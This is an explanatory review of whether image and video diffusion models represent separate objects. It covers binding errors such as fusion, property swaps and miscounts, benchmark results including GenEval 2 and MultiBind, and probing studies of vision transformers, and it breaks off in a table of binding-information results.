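# Do image and video generators represent distinct objects, and what do their errors reveal?

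## What would it mean for a generator to represent an object?

Image and video generators are machine-learning models that produce pictures or video clips, usually from a written description called a prompt. Current generators draw people, animals and tools that viewers recognise at once. But they also sometimes fuse two objects that should be separate, or make them share parts or swap properties, which a human illustrator would hardly ever do.

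*The Attention Triangle in Audio-Video Models* (Polaczek, Kraicer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from LTX-2, an open model that generates video together with sound. The prompt described a grey-bearded pirate with a green-and-red macaw on his shoulder, and specified that only the parrot speaks. In the resulting clip, the pirate had parrot-like features and did the talking. *Obtaining Favorable Layouts for Multiple Object Generation* (2024) shows a similar error in still images from older models, in which a goat and a duck blend.

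We can't tell from the clip alone why the model merged the pirate and the parrot. It may have had only a pool of pirate features and parrot features, without representing two separate objects. It might instead have kept the two separate through most of its computation and mixed them late, or kept their looks separate but not their voices. Distinguishing these cases requires some knowledge of how a generator works and a definition of "representing an object" that is precise enough to test.

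### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most current generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. Training uses pictures with captions. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and restores them, first turns each picture into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent. The training program then mixes random noise into the latent, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that almost nothing of the picture remains:

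x_t = a_t · x_0 + s_t · ε

Here x_0 is the clean latent, ε is the noise, and a_t and s_t set the proportions at noise level t. A second network, the denoiser, receives the noisy latent x_t, the noise level and the caption c, and produces an estimate ε_θ of the noise. Training adjusts the denoiser to make the squared error small on average, over many pictures and noise levels:

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

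Some models estimate a related quantity instead of the noise, but the difference matters little here. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, runs the denoiser, removes part of the estimated noise and repeats, often for tens of steps. The autoencoder then expands the finished latent into pixels.

In many recent models the denoiser is a transformer, a network that handles its input as a set of units, here small squares of the latent called patches. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels might shrink to a latent of 128 by 128 positions, which would give 4,096 patches of two by two positions. Each patch has a vector of activations, which every layer updates.

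Patches exchange information through attention. Each patch has a query vector, and each source of information has a key and a value. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its value gets, and the patch receives the weighted average of the values. In self-attention the sources are the patches of the picture, so a patch on the parrot's wing can take in colour from the rest of the wing or from the pirate's coat. In cross-attention the sources are the words of the prompt, which another network, the text encoder, has converted into vectors. (Some newer designs put words and patches into one sequence and use a single attention operation for both.) Attention mixes information softly and across the whole scene, as Polaczek and colleagues point out, and no rule in it restricts the word "parrot" to one set of patches.

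Video models add time to the grid. Early systems such as Make-A-Video and Imagen Video added motion layers to existing image generators. Later ones such as CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo use transformers trained on large amounts of video. A patch then covers a small area over a short stretch of time, and self-attention can connect it with patches from other moments. Many of these models denoise all the frames of a clip together. This matters for objects that pass out of sight, because patches showing a ball coming out from behind a screen can draw directly on patches showing it going in.

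The training objective sums the error over the numbers in the latent, and a number in the parrot's region counts as much as one in the sky. It has no term for individual objects, for how many animals the scene contains, or for which of them has the beard. Captions name objects, but each caption is paired with the whole picture and does not mark which patches the word "parrot" covers.

A network with this objective might still benefit from representing objects. In *Binding via Reconstruction Clustering*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2015) defined an object as a group of pixels that help to predict one another and carry no information about pixels outside the group. If one corner of a square is corrupted, the network can infer the original pixels from the rest of the square but not from a nearby triangle. A network that removes noise well should therefore have learned something about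 which pixels belong together. The researchers tested this on six sets of simple black-and-white images, training 100 small denoising networks on each. On every set, the networks with lower denoising error also did better when used to sort pixels into objects.

This result shows that information about which parts belong together helps with denoising, at least in simple images. It doesn't show whether a large denoiser keeps objects apart without outside help, because the sorting came from a clustering procedure that Greff and colleagues wrapped around the network. In the main experiments, the network had also trained on pictures of single objects. When they trained it on pictures with several objects, the method worked only after they forced each pixel wholly into one cluster, and the scores fell.

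### The binding problem

Researchers on brains and neural networks met this difficulty long before image generators existed. Von der Malsburg's *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function* credits the standard illustration to Frank Rosenblatt's 1961 book on perceptrons, an early type of neural network. The example is a visual system with four neurons. One responds to a triangle anywhere in view, one to a square anywhere, one to any object in the upper half and one to any object in the lower half. The system works when only one object is in view. But all four neurons fire both when a square is above a triangle and when a triangle is above a square. An output neuron that fires in response to "square" together with "top" therefore responds to both scenes, even though the square is on top in only one of them.

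The features in this example are all correct, but the system has no record of which ones belong to the same object. Representing which features belong together is called binding. Von der Malsburg (1981), in *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*, traced the problem to conventional brain theory, which had no way to express relations between active cells. He called the result the superposition catastrophe, because the features of several objects are mixed together.

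One solution is to give every combination its own neuron, such as one for square-on-top and another for triangle-below. The number of neurons needed then grows very quickly. Four attributes with ten possible values each require 40 neurons if each value has its own neuron, but 10,000 if each combination does. Such a system also has no neuron for a combination it hasn't encountered before. Von der Malsburg preferred a dynamic solution in which the neurons for one object fire in synchrony, within fractions of a second, and neurons for different objects fire at different moments. Researchers still dispute whether brains work this way.

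A diffusion transformer can bind features more easily than the four neurons can, because it has a separate vector for every patch. The upper patches can encode "square" and the lower ones "triangle", so each shape is tied to its position. Greff and colleagues made the same point in 2015 about convolutional networks, which apply one set of feature detectors at every location. But position alone doesn't identify which patches belong to the same object. A parrot covers many patches, and something has to mark them as one parrot. When two animals touch, neighbouring patches belong to different animals. When an animal walks across the frame, its features have to move to new patches and still count as the same animal's. The vectors for the prompt's words also have no position in the image until attention gives them one.

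People make binding errors too. The psychologist Anne Treisman proposed that the visual system registers features such as colour and shape separately, and that focused attention to a location joins them into an object. Without enough attention, people can combine features wrongly, producing what she called illusory conjunctions. *The structure of illusory conjunctions reveals hierarchical binding of multipart objects* gives a typical case in which a person briefly sees a red X and a yellow Y but may report a yellow X and a red Y. Such errors are more common between similar items.

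In a 1982 experiment by Treisman and Hilary Schmidt, people under a heavy attentional load wrongly combined features more often than they reported features that were not there. *Illusory conjunctions*, a later study, argues that the experiment varied other things along with the load, including how long people saw the display and how soon they reported it. Kristjánsson (2020) describes the wider theory as sometimes supported, sometimes corrected and still remarkably influential.

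For generators, the existence of these errors matters more than the dispute about attention. Humans represent separate objects, yet they sometimes attribute one object's colour to another. So a model that swaps colours in a picture may still usually represent objects separately.

In later work on objects over time, Treisman, Daniel Kahneman and Brian Gibbs proposed that the visual system opens an "object file" for each thing it picks out. *A category theory perspective on the Language of Thought* adopts Green and Quilty-Dunn's definition, in which an object file keeps referring to the same external thing as time passes, and stores and updates that thing's properties.

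The evidence comes from the object-reviewing experiment, described in *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (Peters and Kriegeskorte, 2021). A viewer sees two shapes with a letter in each. The letters vanish, the shapes may change places, and one letter comes back for the viewer to name. People name it faster if it returns in the shape that held it before, even when that shape has moved. Evidently, they associate the letter with the shape and not just with the location. Kahneman and his co-authors illustrated the idea with the onlookers' cry "It's a bird; it's a plane; it's Superman!", in which "it" refers to the same thing throughout, although the category changes twice.

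Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) combined these ideas for machine learning in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*. They divided the problem into segregation (forming entities out of raw input), representation (keeping the information about each entity separate inside the network) and composition (using the entities to make inferences, predictions and actions). This division helps diagnose errors, because a model could segregate a parrot and a pirate correctly and still confuse them in a later computation. They argued that the neural networks of the time generalised less well than people because the networks could not bind information flexibly enough. One remedy they surveyed is to build in slots, separate vectors that each hold one object. The generators in common use have no slots, so any object representations in them would have to come from training.

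### What counts as one object

All of this assumes that we can say where one object ends and the next begins. The best-known answer comes from Elizabeth Spelke's research on infants. In *Principles of Object Perception* (1990), she argued that infants divide what they see into connected bodies that move as wholes and move separately from one another.

In one experiment, four-month-olds watched a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block until they lost interest. They then saw either a complete rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. Infants tend to look longer at what seems new to them. If the two visible ends had moved together behind the block, the infants looked longer at the broken rod, which suggests that they had seen the original as one object. They did so whether or not the visible parts matched in colour and texture. If the rod had stood still, they looked equally at both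 displays. Three-month-olds treated two touching, motionless objects as one unit even when the objects differed in colour, texture and shape.

Spelke summarised the findings in four principles. Points on one object connect through its surface (cohesion). Distinct objects have a boundary between them (boundedness). Objects keep their shape as they move (rigidity), and they affect each other only on contact (no action at a distance). Boundedness implies that two objects cannot contain the same piece of surface. A merging failure breaks this rule when, for example, a patch of cheek belongs to both the pirate and the parrot.

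A definition in terms of motion suits video models better than image models, which are trained on still pictures. An image model has to learn where objects end from colour, form, captions and the variety of scenes. Adults also use colour and form, so the lack of motion doesn't rule out representing objects, but it does mean that image models learn to do so differently from infants.

The definition also leaves gaps, as Spelke acknowledged. It does not separate a horse from its rider while the two move together. Peters and Kriegeskorte quote a blunter test, "grab some and pull", in which the object is whatever comes away with your hand. Greff and colleagues add that the right division depends on the task. It helps to treat a stack of chairs as one object when carrying it to another room, but not when counting the chairs. Anyone testing a generator therefore has to decide in advance which division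 to score, and a model that groups a rider with the horse has not necessarily failed.

### Four senses of "represents an object"

Claims that a generator does or does not represent objects often run together several different things. Four senses are worth separating, here in rough order of difficulty:

1. Category. The model's activations differ according to whether the scene contains, say, a dog. This is compatible with having no idea how many dogs there are or where one of them stops. Peters and Kriegeskorte distinguish "things", which the visual system picks out individually, from "stuff", which it records only as summary statistics such as texture. A model could represent dogs purely as stuff.
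2. Separation. The activations mark which patches belong to one thing and which to its surroundings. Telling dog from grass is the easy case. The hard case is two dogs side by side, where a map of everything dog-like shows a single blob.
3. Binding. The activations tie features to a particular instance: this dog has the red collar and that one the blue. A list of the colours and collars in the scene is not enough.
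4. Persistence. The activations treat an instance as the same one from moment to moment, including after it has passed behind something. Two different dogs of the same breed should not count as one because they look alike.

The four are listed in order of difficulty, but a model need not acquire them in that order. The Superman example shows that persistence can survive a change of category. Peters and Kriegeskorte also describe the "tunnel effect", in which viewers may still see one object when it goes behind a screen and comes out a different colour. A test that measures persistence only by whether an object's appearance stays the same would miss this.

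Partial or patchy persistence should also count as persistence, because a generator shouldn't have to do better than people. According to the same review, people can usually track about three or four moving objects at once, or up to eight if the objects move slowly. When the objects suddenly disappear, people can report where they were and how they were moving but have trouble recalling their shape and colour. People can also forget one feature of an object and remember another.

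In all four senses, the model must also use the information. An activation pattern that tracks the parrot but has no effect on what the model draws would not be an object representation.

### What probes and interventions can show

Researchers usually look for information inside a model with a probe. They freeze the model, record its activations on many pictures and train a small classifier to predict some fact about each picture from those activations. To test separation, for instance, they might give the classifier the activations of two patches and train it to predict whether both lie on the same dog. If it succeeds on new pictures, the activations contain information about the answer.

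A high score may not show much about the model, because a powerful enough probe may work out much of the answer itself. To check for this, researchers use a control task, in which they replace the true labels with arbitrary but fixed ones, such as a random label for each kind of object, and train the same probe again. If it learns the arbitrary labels almost as well, its score on the real question reflects the probe more than the model. Comparing the result with a probe trained on raw pixels is equally important. Two patches that are close together and similar in colour usually lie on the same object, so a probe could score well without the model having added anything. An untrained model is another useful baseline.

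Even a probe that passes every check shows only that the generator contains the information, not that it uses it. There is a close parallel in Spelke's studies of infants. Young infants can detect when two edges line up, and some of the evidence for this comes from the same displays used in the object experiments. Yet they did not use the alignment to decide whether two visible parts belonged to one object. An experimenter who measured only what the infants could detect would have wrongly predicted that they did.

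To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to intervene by changing the model's activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted. If a pattern of activations holds the parrot's colour, changing that pattern should recolour the parrot and leave the pirate unchanged. A change that ruins the whole picture proves little, because almost any large disturbance would do that.

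Polaczek and colleagues intervened on the pirate clip by adjusting the attention between LTX-2's text, video and audio streams. Adjusting only the links from the text restored the pirate's proper appearance, but he went on speaking. Adjusting only the link between audio and video moved the voice to the parrot, but the pirate kept his parrot-like features. Both errors disappeared only when all the links were adjusted together. These interventions show that appearance and voice could go wrong and be corrected separately, so there is no single answer to whether the model bound the features correctly in this clip.

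They also compared LTX-2 with its version without audio, which shares the same visual network. In the paired examples they show, the version without audio did not have the failures. This suggests that the link between audio and video is a major contributor, though they note that it does not establish why the link fails. They suspect it fails partly because the audio units have a position in time but none within the frame.

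The repair method takes from the prompt which character should speak and which is the competitor, then strengthens or weakens attention accordingly. The corrected clip therefore shows that LTX-2 can keep pirate and parrot apart when someone supplies the assignment, but not whether the model had already worked out the assignment and failed to use it, or had never worked it out. An intervention with no visible effect is also hard to interpret, because a network may hold the same information in several places, and changing one copy may not be enough to change the output.

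## How often do image generators confuse objects, and does more training data cure it?

Image generators make five main kinds of error about the objects in still pictures, and some have become much rarer than others:

- Omission: an object that the prompt asks for is missing. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, asked small models for pairs of objects that never appeared together in training, such as two laptops, and often got only one object.
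- Fusion: two objects run into one or share parts, like the blended goat and duck. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, show a picture of two dogs in which one dog has two faces.
- Exchange of properties: a feature ends up on the wrong object. In one example from Tian, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBind*, the generator Qwen-Image-Edit gives a person the right hairstyle but someone else's clothes.
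- Miscount: the picture contains too many or too few of something. The prompt "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" led the generator Flux.1-dev to draw white bicycles in front of plastic cows. An automatic judge found both numbers wrong and everything else right.
- Wrong relation: the prompt asks for a backpack to the right of a sandwich, but the backpack is behind the sandwich and to its left.

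One picture can contain several of these errors. Kamath and colleagues describe a prompt for three green candles, and six red kangaroos to the right of a green koala. The candles and the koala came out correctly, but the kangaroos were wrong in number, colour and position. As with the pirate and the parrot, we can't tell the cause from the type of error. A model that draws a dog with two faces may have failed to keep two dogs apart, or it may have drawn one dog's face twice.

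### Simple prompts and longer ones

For several years the usual test of such errors was GenEval, released in 2023. Its 553 short prompts specify one object, two objects, an object's colour, two to four of the same object, the relative position of two objects, or two objects with a colour for each. GenEval scores the pictures with an object detector that finds the objects, a second model that identifies their colours, and a formula that works out their relative positions from the boxes the detector draws around them.

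Kamath and colleagues instead had three people grade each picture from eight generators. Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022, got 42.5% of the prompts right, and its successor Stable Diffusion XL got 56.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the 2025 Google model better known as Nano Banana, got 93.1%. Its score rose to 96.7% with longer, more detailed versions of the prompts, a kind of rewriting that many recent systems use.

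With rewritten prompts, four models that Kamath and colleagues class as state of the art (Gemini, Flux.1-dev, Bagel and Qwen-Image) each scored at least 94.8%. They call GenEval saturated because it leaves little room to tell good models apart or measure further progress. The scoring software had obscured this by giving Gemini only 75.4% on the original prompts, 17.7 points less than human raters did. Its detector had been trained on ordinary photographs and misread some of the newer pictures. For example, it mistook a toothbrush, correctly placed above a bus, for a bird.

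On simple prompts, most of the well-known failures of early models have disappeared. But the human scores are a poor measure of fusion, because raters judged both whether the picture matched the prompt and whether the objects were well formed, and only the first judgment counted towards the score. Under the study's instructions, the picture with the two-faced dog counts as a correct picture of two dogs.

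GenEval 2, Kamath and colleagues' proposed replacement, has 800 prompts, each combining three to ten elements (objects, attributes, numbers or relations). For example, one ten-element prompt describes seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants. Human raters marked each element separately on half of the prompts. The table gives the percentage of elements they marked correct.

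| Model | Objects | Attributes | Counts | Positions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 55.1 | 30.4 | 22.3 | 11.7 | 17.8 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 74.1 | 42.4 | 28.7 | 16.0 | 28.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 91.6 | 70.3 | 52.2 | 39.5 | 55.6 |
| Qwen-Image | 99.1 | 85.6 | 70.3 | 60.2 | 71.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 99.0 | 91.4 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 86.7 |

The two strongest models almost never leave out a whole kind of object. If a prompt asks for three cows and the image shows two, that is treated as a counting error. The models also get most attributes right, and many of their attribute errors give one object an attribute that belongs to another in the prompt. Even Gemini gets numbers and positions wrong about three times in ten.

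A prompt counts as correct only if the generator gets every element right. By this standard, Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts did best, at 35.8%. Gemini scored 31.0% without rewriting, and its score fell from 58% on prompts with three elements to 36% with six and 4% with ten.

Much of this drop in accuracy occurs because crowded scenes have more elements to get right. Gemini got 84.4% of individual elements right. If errors were independent, the chance of getting all n elements right would be 0.844ⁿ, which is 60% for three elements, 36% for six and 18% for ten. The first two figures are very close to what the raters found. Gemini does clearly worse than this calculation predicts only on the longest prompts. Objects may interfere with one another in those scenes, but long prompts probably also contain a larger share of relations, which are hard in short prompts too. The raters' result for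 each prompt length is also based on only 50 pictures.

### Several particular people in one picture

Any sheep and any flamingo will satisfy a GenEval 2 prompt for those animals. Users now often supply photographs of particular people and ask for all of them in one scene, which makes binding harder. Tian and colleagues built a test for this from 508 real photographs of two to four people. The generator has to recreate each photograph from a reference picture of each person, a picture of the background without them, and a description that averages 474 words and refers to the people as Subject A, Subject B and so on.

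Software compares each generated person with every person in the original, separately for face, general appearance, pose and expression. For each pair it computes

Δ_ij = sim(generated person i, original person j) − sim(original person i, original person j)

where sim measures how alike two people are in the feature concerned. The subtraction matters because some people resemble each other to begin with. When i and j are different people, a large positive Δ_ij means that generation has moved person i towards person j. When they are the same person, a large negative value means that the generated person has lost their own features. Thresholds chosen to agree with human judgements turn these numbers into yes-or-no answers, from which Tian and colleagues define four patterns:

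- Drift: a generated person no longer matches their own original, but has not moved towards anyone else.
- Swap: at least one person matches someone else's original, and no original or generated person has more than one match.
- Dominance: everyone in the picture matches the same original person.
- Blending: one generated person matches two or more originals.

The results for faces are below. Success and drift are percentages of people, and the other columns are percentages of pictures.

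| Model | Success | Drift | Swap | Dominance | Blending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 84.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 25.3 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 82.3 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 24.4 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 58.6 | 5.3 | 3.2 | 14.5 | 53.7 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 38.7 | 45.6 | 11.6 | 3.7 | 15.8 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 43.7 | 20.1 | 17.1 | 11.7 | 31.5 |
| OmniGen2 | 41.9 | 27.5 | 18.2 | 16.0 | 26.5 |

Seedream and HunyuanImage fail in nearly opposite ways. Seedream usually keeps each person's facial features but often adds some of another person's, so a test that compared each person only with their own original would find a problem in just 12.1% of cases. HunyuanImage more often loses the face altogether. Its low blending rate doesn't show that it keeps people apart better, because a face it has failed to preserve can't blend with another. Drift occurs when a model fails to retain an object's features,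 while the other three patterns occur when it fails to keep them with the right object.

The rate at which a model confuses objects also depends heavily on the feature. Nano Banana Pro gets general appearance right for 95.4% of people and GPT-Image-1.5 for 94.5%, while Qwen-Image-Edit swaps appearance in 22.9% of pictures. Nearly all of Nano Banana Pro's pose errors are drift (30.8% of people), and it confuses only 1.2% of people with someone else.

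The most striking figure is that the two best models blended faces in about a quarter of their pictures, but it calls for some caution. A generator that makes all faces slightly more alike, for example by smoothing them, could make people's faces score as more similar without transferring any features from one person to another.

### The newest generators

Google and OpenAI have released newer versions of all their models in these tests. Google announced Nano Banana 2 in February 2026 (Raisinghani, 2026, *Nano Banana 2*), and by November it was moving its image app to Nano Banana 2.1, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) presents two models for developers, GPT-Image-2.5 Flare and GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst. It describes more precise editing and better preservation of people from reference photographs,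 but gives no scores for counting, positions or binding.

Popular rankings don't measure how often image generators confuse objects. *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* reports that Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image-1.5 nearly tied on a leaderboard where people choose which of two pictures they prefer. People may well prefer an attractive picture with five flamingos to a plain one with the requested seven.

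The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT Images 2.0* lists remaining weaknesses in tasks that need a coherent physical model of the world, in details on hidden or reversed surfaces, and in very dense or repetitive detail. The design company Kittl reports that the model card for Nano Banana 2 Lite, a faster version of Nano Banana 2, mentions occasional confusion of left and right. These reports don't show how often the errors occur.

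The newer systems also work differently. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation* reports that OpenAI's system has a reasoning stage before it generates a picture, as Nano Banana Pro does. Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text* adds that OpenAI's system can check its own output. The error rates above probably overstate those of current products. But a system that plans a scene in words, or rejects a bad picture and tries again, can make fewer visible errors even if its image network represents objects the same way as before.

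### Testing the effect of data

Better models have usually been trained on more data, but their makers also changed captions, network designs and prompt rewriting, so the rise from 42.5% to 96.7% can't show how much the extra data contributed.

People often suspect that generators fail on whatever is rare in their training data. Jeong and colleagues found some support for this in the captions of LAION-2B, a large collection of web images. Stable Diffusion 3 is more accurate at drawing a given number of objects when that number appears more often in the captions. But pictures of nine things are both rarer and more crowded than pictures of two, so the correlation doesn't show whether rarity or crowding causes the errors.

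To separate them, Jeong and colleagues made a set of computer-rendered scenes called MOSAIC, in which they controlled every object. The scenes show simple shapes from above, and no object hides another. They come in three sets:

- Attribution: one sphere and one cube, each in one of ten colours, which gives 100 combinations.
- Spatial relations: a brown sphere at a random position and a second sphere in one of ten directions from it.
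- Counting: one to ten identical spheres at random positions.

They trained small diffusion models from scratch on 2,000, 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 pictures. All ten categories were equally common in the uniform version of the data, while the skewed version used proportions modelled on the web captions. With 100,000 pictures, the skewed version had 22,550 in the most common category and 3,000 in the rarest.

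The models had about 90 million parameters and used either a U-Net, the convolutional denoiser in older generators such as Stable Diffusion 2, or a small version of the diffusion transformer in Stable Diffusion 3. Each received a simple code for the colours, direction or number instead of a written prompt. Separate classifiers, which were almost perfectly accurate on known pictures, then checked the generated images.

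Both designs scored above 90% on attribution and spatial relations with every amount of data, skewed or not. Counting accuracy depended much more on the amount of data than on skew. With 2,000 pictures the models were almost perfect, but only because they reproduced training pictures. With 10,000 there were too many to memorise but too few to learn to count in general, and accuracy dropped sharply. At that size a U-Net drew one sphere correctly every time but ten spheres only 44% of the time, even though all the numbers were equally common in training. With 100,000 pictures, a 90-million-parameter model reached 96.2% across all the numbers.

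Counting is hard partly because the pictures contain more objects. Jeong and colleagues tested this by adding objects to the colour and direction sets, up to ten per picture. With 10,000 training pictures, accuracy on colours and directions then fell too, though less than on counting, and it fell less for the transformer than for the U-Net.

Counting also got worse during training on the smaller sets, while the training error kept falling. A U-Net trained on 10,000 pictures drew roughly the right number of objects after 2,000 steps but too few after 20,000. The pictures stayed sharp throughout. Mixing shapes, sizes and colours made counting harder, so the errors were not just due to identical spheres being easy to confuse.

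Counting became much easier when each object had its own region of the picture. In a more realistic version with cars on varied backgrounds, accuracy after 10,000 pictures was 99.2% with fixed regions, compared with 70.0% with random positions. Jeong and colleagues take this as a sign that a built-in sense of layout would help. But the regions were always filled in the same order, with one object in the first region, two in the first and second, and so on. A model could therefore succeed by learning one layout for each number, without keeping track of separate objects.

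### New combinations of familiar things

In a second series of experiments, the models saw every colour, number and direction in training but not every combination. For example, Jeong and colleagues laid out the 100 possible pairs of numbers and colours in a ten-by-ten table, where each diagonal contains every number once and every colour once. They left none, one, three, five or eight of the ten diagonals out of training. With eight left out, the model saw each number in only two colours.

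Removing more diagonals lowered accuracy on the missing pairs. More training data raised accuracy in all three tasks, but neither more data nor longer training closed the gap. The models did best on attribution, worse on counting, and worst on spatial relations. The U-Net's accuracy dropped sharply once more than half of the pairs were missing. The order of difficulty differs from the earlier one because the models had learned directions easily when they saw every direction they would have to draw.

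The types of error also differed. With half of the pairs missing, numbers were typically off by one, while direction errors had no clear pattern. In attribution, colours shifted to similar ones, such as purple to red or blue. This is a failure to produce the right colour in a new setting, which is different from giving the sphere's colour to the cube.

The two laptops come from a version of this experiment with everyday objects, such as dogs, chairs and bicycles, and two objects in every picture. Models often drew only one object when asked for a pair they hadn't seen. But the first diagonal that Jeong and colleagues removed contains the pairs of the same kind, such as two laptops. A model asked for two laptops had therefore never seen two objects of the same kind together, and may have learned that a picture contains at most one of each.

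When Jeong and colleagues replaced the codes with written prompts and a standard text encoder, the transformer did somewhat better on new combinations. Its accuracy still fell as more pairs were left out, so the codes were not the main cause of these failures.

### Do small models tell us about large ones?

To get closer to real generators, Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3, which means they continued its training on new data, in this case about 1,500 captioned pictures. They trained only a small set of added weights. The model became more accurate on spatial relations but worse at counting, even though the training error fell in both cases. So the instability in counting is not limited to tiny models trained from scratch. But the set of 1,500 pictures was smaller than any of the MOSAIC sets, so the experiment did not test what a lot of extra data would do to a large model.

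GenEval 2's results fit MOSAIC fairly well. Gemini is much better at attributes than at numbers or positions, which would make sense if crowded scenes make counting hard and unfamiliar combinations make positions hard. But nobody outside Google knows which combinations were in Gemini's training data, so the results can't confirm this explanation.

In MOSAIC, a small diffusion model with no slots for objects learned to draw up to ten separate spheres with 96.2% accuracy, so neither the training objective nor the design of an ordinary diffusion model rules this out. But it needed 100,000 pictures of a very simple world. With randomly placed cars and varied backgrounds, a network about twice as large reached 87.2% after training on the same number of pictures. Real photographs vary far more, so even billions of them may contain few examples of each kind of crowded scene.

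The experiments by Jeong and colleagues cannot establish their conclusion that current diffusion models lack mechanisms for composing several objects. Accuracy on new combinations was still rising when the training set reached 100,000 pictures, and training on each number in only two colours gives a network little evidence that number and colour are independent. The training data for large generators includes most common objects in many colours, numbers and settings.

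## How is binding measured, and what do the measurements find in vision networks?

Researchers developed the most precise tests of binding on networks that recognise images rather than generate them. Most of these networks are vision transformers, which process patches much as a diffusion transformer does but start from a finished picture instead of noise. Many also have an extra vector, called the summary token, that represents the whole picture.

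The networks differ mainly in how they were trained. DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 learn without labels to produce consistent representations of altered versions of the same picture. CLIP and SigLIP learn to match pictures with captions. Supervised networks learn to name the main object in a photograph. A masked autoencoder (MAE) receives a few patches of a picture and learns to reconstruct the rest, so its training is the most similar to a diffusion model's.

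### Comparing pairs of patches

In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network's activations can be used to tell if two image patches lie on the same object, a relation they call IsSameObject. They divided photographs from ADE20K, a dataset in which objects are outlined, into a 37 by 37 grid of patches. At each layer of the frozen network, they trained a probe to estimate the probability that two patches lie on the same object from the patches' vectors.

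The simplest probe is linear:

σ(w·x + w·y + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result into a probability. Each patch adds to the score separately, which is a serious limitation. Suppose that one number in the vectors is +1 on the left dog and −1 on the right dog. Two patches on the left dog then add up to 2, two on the right dog to −2, and one on each to 0. No single cutoff separates both 2 and −2 from 0. Multiplying the numbers works, because it gives 1 for either dog and −1 for a mixed pair. The quadratic probe uses products of this kind:

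σ(xᵀW y + b)

Here W is a grid of learned weights, one for each product of a number in x and a number in y. Attention also multiplies queries with keys to compare them, so later layers could in principle use the same information.

On DINOv2-Large, the quadratic probe classified 90.2% of pairs correctly at its best layer, about three-quarters of the way through the network. Always answering "different" would score 72.6%, since most pairs lie on different objects. A threshold on the distance between the two vectors scored 77.2%. The quadratic probe also did better than the linear probe and a probe that first assigned each patch to a category and then compared the categories.

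A harder test used a picture with two identical red cars, a third red car of another make and a red boat. In early layers, the probe grouped patches with similar surfaces. In the middle layers, it largely separated the cars, but in later layers it increasingly grouped all the red cars together as one object.

Li and colleagues also looked for the part of the activations that holds this distinction. They placed four identical cars in one picture, aligned identically with the patch grid, and subtracted the vectors of one car's patches from those of the matching patches on the other three. Appearance should cancel out, leaving whatever marks one car as different from another. The differences formed three clusters, one for each of the other cars, and three directions in the activations were enough to separate them. Li and colleagues concluded that binding occupies a low-dimensional subspace of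 the activation space. However, the subtraction doesn't remove differences in position, so a record of where each car is might produce similar clusters.

At layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, they then shuffled the part of the activations that the probe uses among the patches of each picture. They retrained a simple readout to outline individual objects, and its overlap with the correct outlines fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. When they instead gave every patch of an object the average of that object's binding vectors, the overlap rose to 37.0%. Shuffling also increased the network's error on its own training task from 0.618 to 0.675.

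This is some evidence that the network uses the information, but the experiment needs a control that shuffles an unrelated part of the activations of the same size. Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks.

### Binding information in bits

IsSameObject is about which patches belong together, and doesn't directly measure whether a network ties a colour to the right shape. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, proposed a measure that does. They describe each scene with two lists. The feature code F records which features are present anywhere in the scene, and the object code O records which combinations of features are present as objects. If Z is the network's representation of the scene, the binding information in it is

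I(O;Z) = H(O) − H(O|Z)

H(O) is the uncertainty, in bits, about which objects are present, and H(O|Z) is the uncertainty that remains once Z is known. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities.

For example, suppose there are only two possible scenes, both equally likely. One contains a red square and a blue circle, the other a blue square and a red circle. Both have the same feature code (red, blue, square, circle), so the features give 0 bits of information about which scene it is. H(O) is 1 bit. A representation that always distinguishes the scenes has 1 bit of binding information, and one that records only the features has none. If guesses based on the representation are right 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, which leaves about 0.53 bits of binding information.

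With more scenes, this measure can give credit for features alone. Suppose that two more scenes are possible, which are the same as the first two but with green in place of blue, and that all four are equally likely. H(O) is now 2 bits. A representation that records only the features still reveals whether the second colour is blue or green, so it scores 1 bit without binding anything. Huang and colleagues therefore also use a version conditioned on the feature code, which equals

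I(O;Z) − I(F;Z)

For the features-only representation, this gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

In practice, a probe estimates the remaining uncertainty. An imperfect probe overestimates it, so the first measure tends to be too low. The conditioned version also depends on a second probe, for the features, and can be too high or too low.

Huang and colleagues tested DINOv2-Large on pictures of 18 objects, each with one of eight colours and one of eight shapes. The object code had 39.9 bits of uncertainty, and the feature code had 7.0 bits. The table shows how much of the available binding information each probe recovered.

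| Part of the network and probe | Binding information | Conditioned on features |
|---|---|---|
| Summary token, linear | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary token, quadratic | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Summary token, deep network | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All patch vectors, attention | 92.2% | 94.1% |

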